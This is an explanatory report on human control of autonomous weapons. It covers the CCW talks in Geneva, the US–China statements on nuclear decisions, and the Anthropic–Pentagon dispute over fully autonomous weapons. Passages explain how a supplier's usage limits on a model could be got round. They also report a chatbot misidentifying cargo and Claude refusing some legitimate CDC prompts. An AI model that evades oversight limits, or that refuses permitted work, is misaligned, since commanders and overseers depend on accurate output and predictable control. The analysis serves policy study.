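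In 2016 France's diplomats set a very high threshold for autonomy. They told the talks that a lethal autonomous weapon had no human supervision at all and no link of any kind to the chain of command, and that such weapons did not exist. France later divided lethal weapons with autonomous functions into "fully" and "partially" autonomous ones and renounced only the fully autonomous ones.

Britain's armed forces used an even stricter definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for machines capable of understanding higher-level intent. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that this was out of step with other governments. Britain could have supported a ban on weapons meeting this definition without changing anything in its arsenal.

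The talks moved towards the question of how people stay in control of the use of force. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, gives three reasons for focusing on human control. Governments widely supported the idea, although they used different terms for it. It avoided definitions that new technology would soon make outdated. It also addressed people's main worry, losing control over who gets hurt. By 2019 the experts had agreed on 11 guiding principles, including one that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

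Agreement on principles did not quickly lead to rules. In 2021 the experts could not agree on a report. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* records that the chair published a summary instead. Their 2023 report mentioned practical limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. These limits closely resemble measures the SIPRI and Red Cross study had proposed.

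### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

Boulanin and colleagues start from the fact that the person who activates an autonomous weapon cannot tell exactly what it will hit, when or where, because its surroundings trigger it. Yet humanitarian law requires that person to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and cancel an attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

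Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search for radars for two hours. At launch, the only enemy radar in the area is on a lorry in an empty field, and the commander correctly judges that attacking it would be lawful. After 90 minutes, the crew parks the lorry beside a clinic. The munition detects the same signal as before and dives, although nobody has judged whether an attack beside the clinic would be lawful.

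Some lawyers hold that the attack legally begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that matches the target profile is in danger. On their view, the commander's assessment at launch must remain valid for the whole two hours.

They propose combining three kinds of control.

- **Limits on how the weapon operates** restrict its task, its types of target, its effects, and the time and area in which it works. They also include ways to switch it off and to make it fail safely. The commander could shorten the search to 20 minutes and confine it to one valley.
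- **Limits on the environment** keep civilians and the weapon apart. The commander could use it only at sea or in a desert, or after civilians have left the area.
- **Limits on how people work with the weapon** let someone supervise it and step in. With a camera and a data link, an operator could see the clinic and call off the dive.

The three kinds of control can make up for one another's weaknesses. If the enemy jams the data link, the operator loses the veto, but the munition still stops searching after 20 minutes. If civilians return to the valley unexpectedly and the link works, the operator may be able to save them by vetoing the attack. However, a shorter search makes the munition less likely to find a radar.

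Unlike a level of autonomy, a duration such as 20 minutes means the same in every army, and a recorder on the munition can measure it. But a treaty could not easily set one figure for all weapons, because two minutes over a crowded market may be more dangerous than 20 over an empty sea.

The study also shows that "human control" attracted governments that disagreed about the technology because they could work on practical measures without first settling how much a machine could ever be trusted to do. At a 2019 workshop, some experts thought engineers might one day build weapons that needed much less control by their users. Others thought the law would always require human judgment, because nobody can calculate how much harm to civilians is excessive. Both groups accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum.

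### The draft text of 2026

The experts worked from a "rolling text" that the chair revised during the talks. On 4 September 2026 they adopted a final report by consensus. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

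The description has a low threshold. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that it depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or its designers' intentions. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the group had considered basing the description on a system's purpose and decided against it. The SAE driving levels, by contrast, depend on the manufacturer's intention. If a weapon can fire without an operator's approval, the manufacturer cannot take it out of the Geneva description's scope by writing in the manual that an operator must approve every shot.

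In den Bosch also explained how the description treats human choice of targets. If the people planning an attack identify a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets. But if they give the weapon only a class of targets, such as radars, and it selects which ones to strike, the weapon remains within the description. The Harpy would therefore fall within it. The Pentagon draws a similar distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

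Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, criticises the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't needed for it to work, such as a military weather station. The new wording may include much looser networks, such as one in which a sensor finds a target, a program at headquarters confirms it, and the nearest drone attacks. An hour later, different machines could do the same job. Inspecting a country's equipment piece by piece would then miss some of its autonomous weapons, because they would exist only while the network was running.

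Most militaries would reject a ban on everything that fits such a broad description. The draft avoids this problem by dividing its rules into prohibitions and restrictions. France, Germany and other European countries had proposed a similar division in 2022, with a treaty that would outlaw weapons operating completely outside human control and regulate the rest. Unlike that proposal, the draft does not use a weapon's degree of autonomy to decide whether it is forbidden.

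The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, would prohibit states from using an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It would also prohibit them from using one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, or directing one at civilians. None of these prohibitions forbids autonomy as such. They would allow a fully autonomous weapon whose effects its users could predict and limit, but not a crude one that hit whatever moved.

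The restrictions apply to every weapon that the description covers. The December draft says that states should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit its types of target, its area, the duration of its operation and the number of attacks it can make on its own;
- prevent it from significantly changing its mission parameters without a human;
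- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

These rules cover several of the features on China's list but treat each one separately. Under China's papers, a weapon that nobody could stop would be banned only if it also killed indiscriminately and had the other three features. Such a weapon would violate one of the December draft's restrictions even without the other features, unless it could destroy or disable itself.

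The final report was weaker than the draft in several respects. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes the changes to Russia, the United States and certain other states. The changes removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Losing traceability would make the rules harder to apply. A traceable weapon leaves a record of what it detected and who authorised it, which is the kind of evidence that the Amsterdam appeal judges wanted from Uber but did not get.

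Governments also interpreted the remaining words differently. Turkey stated for the record that references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that each state should decide what form human control takes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Both countries joined the consensus on the report. A government that held either view could accept a duty of human control and then declare that its existing practice satisfied it. The British and French definitions of "autonomous" had given those countries a similar option.

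### The November 2026 conference

The report went to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November. By September, 76 states had called for negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

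Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that delegates continued the talks informally to get around Russia's veto, and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats also named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among the states that resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

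Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The majority had proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text on the screen at about two on Saturday morning, states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and the states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

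The decision does not say whether the instrument will be binding, and a group of government experts is due to report back with proposals in 2028. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that around 100 nations supported the move and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty.

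The experts can return to the division into prohibitions and restrictions, which the conference did not reject, but they are no longer instructed to include either. Any government that opposes a particular prohibition can keep it out until 2028 and then veto the whole instrument.

### Whether a short ban would be empty

Some diplomats may want to replace the long list of restrictions with a one-sentence ban on fully autonomous weapons. The public would understand it, and both China and France have said they would accept some version of it. The convention's members also set a precedent in 1995, when they adopted a short protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely.

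The protocol on blinding lasers worked partly because it forbade a weapon that armies could have had, and that a Chinese company had already offered for sale. Soldiers could keep their laser rangefinders and target markers, because those had other purposes. It is less clear what a ban on full autonomy would forbid. Under the features China listed or the French definition of 2016, it would cover weapons that nobody admits to having or wanting, while under the American definition it would cover weapons that navies rely on to survive.

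A ban on fully autonomous weapons can do harm even if it forbids nothing today. A government criticised for sending munitions to search for targets over a town for hours could reply that the treaty prohibits only fully autonomous weapons, and that its own munitions have a stop command. The treaty would give that answer some authority. Governments might also decide that they had dealt with the problem and lose interest in limits on time, area and targets.

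The best argument for a short ban is that a weapon's military value can change. In 2016 a weapon with no link to its commanders seemed far-fetched, and officers had little reason to want one. Since then, jamming in Ukraine has cut the links to large numbers of drones, so both sides now have a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. The French definition may come to describe weapons that armies want, and a government that had renounced them early would find it harder to reverse its position. This argument gives little support to the Chinese version, because jamming is no reason to build a weapon that attacks regardless of its target.

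A short ban could have more effect if it named a task. In a September statement to the experts, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for the prohibitions to cover autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross has called for the same since 2021. Such a ban would not cover the Phalanx, which shoots at missiles, or the Harpy, which homes in on radars, although the radar's crew may die. It would forbid a drone that searched a trench for soldiers and chose which ones to kill. Armies could plausibly want that drone, so the ban would constrain them.

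That drawback also makes the ban unlikely to pass in Geneva, where the states that oppose binding rules can veto it. Countries that want a ban could negotiate it elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

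## US–China statements on human control

While the Geneva talks dragged on, the United States and China also discussed human control with each other. They have agreed on very little text, and only one sentence that both governments published reserves a particular military decision for people. That sentence concerns nuclear weapons.

### The sentence from Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In China's first account, printed beside the White House version in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, this statement has the same wording except that the leaders "stressed" the need. A day later, *An Overview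 of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also used "affirmed".

The two governments' accounts differed more in the surrounding sentences. In the American account, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's first account left out both points, but the ministry's overview included them.

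The Chinese wording is slightly ambiguous. In the version given by CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a feature from Chinese state television, it can mean either that the two countries will maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that they will maintain their decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons. Control over use could include aiming and launching the missiles after a leader has given the order, while control over the decision need not. The official English texts refer only to control over the decision.

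The sentence does not mention AI, although it appears in a paragraph about AI. Reporters made the connection explicit. WUTC (2024), an American public radio station, reported that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Read literally, the sentence applies to any machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, so a government could not avoid it by using a simple timer instead of AI.

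Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement, according to a briefing transcript in the American Presidency Project, an online archive. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had reportedly resisted all nuclear arms talks for months before the statement.

### A dialogue and an incident channel

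The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026. At a summit in Washington that September, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents", because Trump prefers to call the technology "super intelligence".

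Neither text limits what a machine may do. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the two sides also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The story calls the Chinese statement "light on details".

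It is unclear whether the incident channel is operating yet. CCTV News quoted Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, as saying he understood that it was. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, described it as still a concept and raised the question of who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report.

Days before the summit, CNN had reported a case that might have needed such a channel. According to CCTV News's account of the CNN story, US forces were preparing to stop and board a merchant ship because an intelligence report had identified it as carrying nuclear material. At the last moment, an officer looked into the report and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Huxiu adds that the ship was Chinese, that the report claimed it was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran, and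 that aircraft were already in the air.

People were involved throughout. An analyst passed on the report, commanders prepared the operation and an officer stopped it, so the operation would have complied with a rule requiring human involvement even if troops had boarded the ship. The mistake came from the analysis of information, as in the cases of credit scores and job applications. It did no harm because somebody had the time and authority to question the report.

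### Three versions of one agreement

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own view, not as an agreement, and does not connect it with military decisions. Xi was repeating an earlier position. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) had reported the phrase in connection with the September summit.

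The longer Chinese text by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, without mentioning any limits on the technology. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

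US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something more specific on the television channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three versions of what the presidents had agreed:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
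- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers every military decision, but it assumes that the machine makes the decision. The other two cover only "major" actions, so they might not apply to a drone that attacks a single lorry. The third concerns only the launch of an operation, so a machine could choose targets by itself once the operation had begun.

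The second version could be very strict or very weak, depending on how "autonomous" is defined. If Bessent meant the word as the Pentagon's directive defines it, the United States would have promised to give up, in major actions, even supervised weapons that select their own targets. If China defined the word by the five features it had listed in Geneva, the second version would forbid almost nothing.

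No written statement from the talks recorded any of the three versions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarised the agreement as requiring humans to "stay in the loop" on major decisions, a stricter phrase than those Bessent had used. It also noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. No joint text had followed by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

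### The phrases on the ten-level scale

Officials and reporters have used "human control", "human involvement" and "human in the loop" as if they meant the same thing, though each phrase can be read strictly or loosely. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a computer needs a person's consent up to level 5, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action.

| Phrase | Strict reading | Loose reading |
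|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Levels 1 to 5: a person approves each action. | Levels 1 to 6: a chance to veto is enough. |
| Human control | Levels 1 to 5: a person approves each action. | Levels 1 to 9: the machine may act first, provided a person can stop it. |
| Human involvement | Levels 1 to 6: a person approves each action or can veto it. | Levels 1 to 10: a person only has to switch the machine on. |

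"Human in the loop" has the narrowest range because specialists mostly reserve it for consent. Politicians and journalists are less careful with it.

Chinese diplomats could adopt the loose reading of "human control" in good faith, since it is close to China's 2022 description of acceptable weapons. A machine at levels 7 to 9 may or may not satisfy this reading, because those levels do not specify whether anyone can interrupt the machine.

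"Human involvement" is the weakest of the three. A commander who sends a munition to search for radars is involved in the attack, even if nobody can contact the munition afterwards. Bessent may have meant much more, but an opponent could hold the United States only to what he said.

Suppose a computer detects an attack and will launch nuclear missiles in ten minutes unless the president cancels. Under the loose reading of "human control", a government could argue that a human controls the decision because the president can stop the launch. Most people would expect the Lima sentence to forbid this machine, and the strict reading does, but the text doesn't specify which reading is correct.

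### What the nuclear sentence leaves out

Even on the strict reading, the sentence applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves both countries free to automate much of what happens before and after that decision, including:

- warning systems that analyse satellite and radar data and report an attack;
- software that chooses which options a leader sees, or recommends one;
- machines that assign missiles to targets once a leader has given the order;
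- conventional weapons and cyberattacks that could damage the other side's nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response.

The sentence also does not specify which human must decide, so a president could delegate the decision to a junior officer without violating it.

The most serious omission from the Lima sentence is probably warning systems. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The sentence would allow a country to replace Petrov with software as long as its leader still gave the order to launch. If the software mistook a false alarm for a real attack, the leader would have to decide whether to launch on the basis of that error.

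This doesn't mean the two governments should have banned such software. In a hypothetical attack, missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 12 minutes to check the warning, and the forces need 8 minutes to carry out an order. That leaves the leader 10 minutes to decide. With software that checks the warning in 2 minutes, the leader has 20. If the software is at least as accurate as the officers, the leader has more control over the decision. If it is less accurate, the leader may spend the extra 10 minutes planning a response to a false alarm.

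The United States had already gone further in its own policy. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing", which has no counterpart in the Lima sentence, would cover at least some warning software.

### A norm to build on, or an empty promise

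The vague wording probably made the Lima sentence possible. China had been unwilling to discuss nuclear arms, and the sentence did not require it to count warheads, describe its command system or define "control". Sullivan presented it as an example of how rivals can manage a shared risk. Once a president has said publicly that humans must control nuclear decisions, a successor who wants to automate a launch has to explain the change. The idea also survived a change of government in Washington, where Bessent claimed agreement on a much wider version. Experts are also looking for narrower commitments. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, for example, an American and a Chinese author discuss steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses.

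A sceptic would answer that the sentence required no concession from either government. Neither has shown any wish to let a computer start a nuclear war, and each can call its existing system "human control". The talks in 2026 give this view some support, because after two years the governments had not turned the sentence into a rule about warning systems or agreed on what "control" meant. The evidence for the wider agreement that Bessent described is an American television interview, and China's account of the same meeting does not mention it.

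The sceptic is right that there is no sign that the sentence has changed what either country builds. It is still a better start than the phrases from Shenzhen, because it names an activity. A country that let a computer order a nuclear launch with nobody able to intervene would clearly be breaking its word. A breach of Xi's wish to keep all AI under human control would be much harder to identify, and Bessent's versions would lead to arguments about which military actions were major.

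### Whether a number would have helped

Biden and Xi could have agreed that no system above level 5 would decide to use nuclear weapons. This would have ruled out a computer that launches unless the president cancels. It might also have ended the negotiation, because both governments would have had to compare their secret procedures with the scale before accepting it.

The United States and China could have ruled out the same computer without using a numbered level of automation, by agreeing that no nuclear weapon may be launched until an authorised person has ordered the launch.

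Neither wording would have let one country verify the other's compliance. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a computer inside a command post waits for an order. The difference between levels 5 and 6 may be a software setting or a line in a secret manual. Each government has reason to hide both, because an enemy who knew the procedure could try to disrupt it. Each would therefore grade its own system, and no court could demand the records. A system would still count as level 5 if the president had only 30 seconds to approve a launch it recommended.

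A precise rule could still have some effect inside each country. The officers and engineers who build a command system know how it works, and they could point out that a proposed change breaks the rule. They would have a weaker case if the rule required only "human control", because their superiors could say that a veto counts as control. The plain sentence about an authorised person would help them as much as a numbered level.

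## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute over fully autonomous weapons

While American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon was arguing over a similar limit with its supplier Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted its contracts to prohibit the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

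The limit applied to a general-purpose system, which makes it harder to enforce than a limit on the Phalanx or the Harpy. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun built for one purpose, whereas the same Claude model can write software, summarise intelligence or rank options, and Anthropic may not know which weapon or procedure uses the model's output.

### The limit Anthropic wanted to keep

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

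Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's limit on weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", and called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy.

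The word "entirely" puts the threshold at the top of the three-level scale, above weapons with a human on the loop. A Phalanx that fires automatically while its crew watches would be partially autonomous by this definition, although under the Pentagon's directive it would be autonomous. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" is less clear, because it could also cover supervised weapons if "autonomous" had the directive's meaning. Amodei also didn't address nominal supervision, such as one operator who is supposed to watch 50 drones at once.

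Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and the necessary guardrails did not exist. Better engineering could therefore remove his objection, as it can for a car that fails Britain's self-driving test. But he did not say what error rate would count as reliable or who would measure it. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

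### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

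Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might subvert government systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei objected that the first threat treated the company as a danger while the second treated Claude as essential.

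Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal, and in September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

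### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract wording on the same page is much narrower. It allows use for all lawful purposes but states that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

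This clause sets no threshold of its own. It applies only where another rule requires human control. The table compares the three positions on weapons whose targets an AI model selects.

| Human role | Anthropic's limit, as Amodei defined it | "All lawful uses" | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each target | Allowed | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |
| An officer can veto each attack | Probably allowed | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful, unless Pentagon policy requires more control |
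| Nobody can intervene after launch | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful, unless Pentagon policy requires human control |

The last two columns are almost the same because a use that breaks the law is already outside "all lawful purposes". The clause in OpenAI's contract adds only that the Pentagon would break the contract if it ignored its own policy on human control. That policy is not very demanding, since the Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons after a review.

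The Pentagon can also rewrite its policy. Suppose it required an officer to be able to stop a certain type of drone, then dropped this requirement. If the clause refers to whatever policy is in force at the time, the Pentagon could then let the model direct that drone with nobody able to stop it, without asking OpenAI to change the contract.

OpenAI says this cannot happen because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) disputes this, based on the published wording, Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law. The wording gives a date for the Pentagon's directive, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, but the separate sentence about human control has no date. Even if a court held that both sentences froze the rules, OpenAI would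 have secured only the policy of early 2026, which does not forbid autonomous weapons.

OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as well. It runs its models in the cloud, with its own software to detect forbidden uses, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its link. But a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a model in the cloud, so this safeguard rules out only some fully autonomous weapons.

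### What a supplier can see

Anthropic could see much less of how its models were used than OpenAI says it can. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic enforced its two limits partly through safeguards built into its models, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. After supplying a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

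Access to the prompts would not necessarily have been enough. In a hypothetical case, an army asks a model to rank 40 suspected rocket launchers by how likely each is to be real. In March, an officer reads each ranking, checks the evidence and decides whether to order a strike. In April, engineers connect the ranking to a group of drones, which attack the top-ranked launcher with nobody able to intervene.

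The army crossed Amodei's threshold between March and April, but the model still receives the same reports and returns the same kind of list. The change is in other software, which the supplier did not write. The dental practice's change of email settings was similar, except that it was made in the system that used the model. A supplier reading every prompt could detect the crossing only if the prompts contained evidence of it, such as a command that let the model launch the drones itself.

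It is also unclear whether a ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons would cover programming. A contractor could use Claude to write targeting software and install that software on a drone, and Claude would not run during the attack. Amodei said that AI models were not reliable enough to "power" fully autonomous weapons, which suggests a model that runs during the attack, but a ban on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" might also cover writing the software. A supplier that wants to forbid both uses would have to say so, and would then have to recognise targeting code among the other code its customers request.

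Training a model to refuse suspicious requests can also block legitimate ones. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A request to rank rocket launchers looks equally suspicious whether or not an officer will check the answer, so a model that refused it would block both uses.

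A supplier may have to ask its customers what they are doing, and Anthropic's experience suggests that asking is risky. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record described Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir, a military contractor, about its technology's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael cited an executive's questions to a contractor about a military operation as a reason to doubt that the company would keep its software working.

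OpenAI's arrangement might do better, mainly because it places OpenAI engineers with security clearances alongside military staff. In the rocket-launcher example, software that scans prompts would probably miss the change, but an engineer working with the army's programmers might hear about it.

Even if Anthropic knew exactly how the military used Claude, a limit on fully autonomous weapons would still allow uses that pose serious dangers, such as intelligence or planning before a strike that people order. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed 156 people by Amnesty International's count. He added that any such use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits.

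### Whether a company should set military limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The objection has some force because Congress and the courts can hold the Pentagon to account for its use of weapons, whereas voters have no say in a company's terms of service. If suppliers defined autonomy differently, a commander would have to know which company's model was in each system before deciding how to use it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, stresses the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses.

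Anthropic had no veto in the sense used for the ten-level scale, because it could not stop an operation in progress. But Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing an urgent threat would then have needed a company's consent. The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is right, the offer of exceptions made the policy more flexible but gave the Pentagon a better argument against it, because under a fixed ban commanders would at least have known in advance what they could do.

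Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon in January that Anthropic had based the proposed restrictions on its knowledge of how the models behaved and where they failed, and was not second-guessing military expertise. Similarly, a tyre manufacturer can state a maximum safe speed without claiming authority over the police force that buys the tyres.

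This is a good argument for a temporary limit, but it depends on evidence that the Pentagon can also gather. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before deployment. If they found that a model could select targets reliably, Anthropic would have to dispute the results or give another reason for the limit. It had already given one when it said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so the Pentagon could reasonably suspect that better test results would not end the disagreement.

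In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose its contractors and negotiate their terms, and so did not have to buy Claude. The company was challenging the supply chain label.

### Two rulings on the supply chain label

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company brought two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first.

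The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that this law covers the risk that anyone, even with good motives, may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. This reasoning could apply to any supplier of AI models that the military expects to update.

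In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law covered only acts that were both intentionally subversive and deceptive, and did not apply to a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to do so.

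Neither court had to decide what counts as a fully autonomous weapon, because nobody had accused the Pentagon of using Claude in one. But the appeals ruling affects whether companies can limit autonomy by contract. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon also barred its other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. If the ruling stands, a company that insists on a similar limit could lose subcontracting work as well as its own contract. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same pressure to agree.

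## Levels of autonomy proposed for AI agents

Anthropic's limit on weapons applied to one kind of task. Researchers have proposed several scales for grading AI agents across many tasks, and someone drafting a prohibition could take a threshold from any of them.

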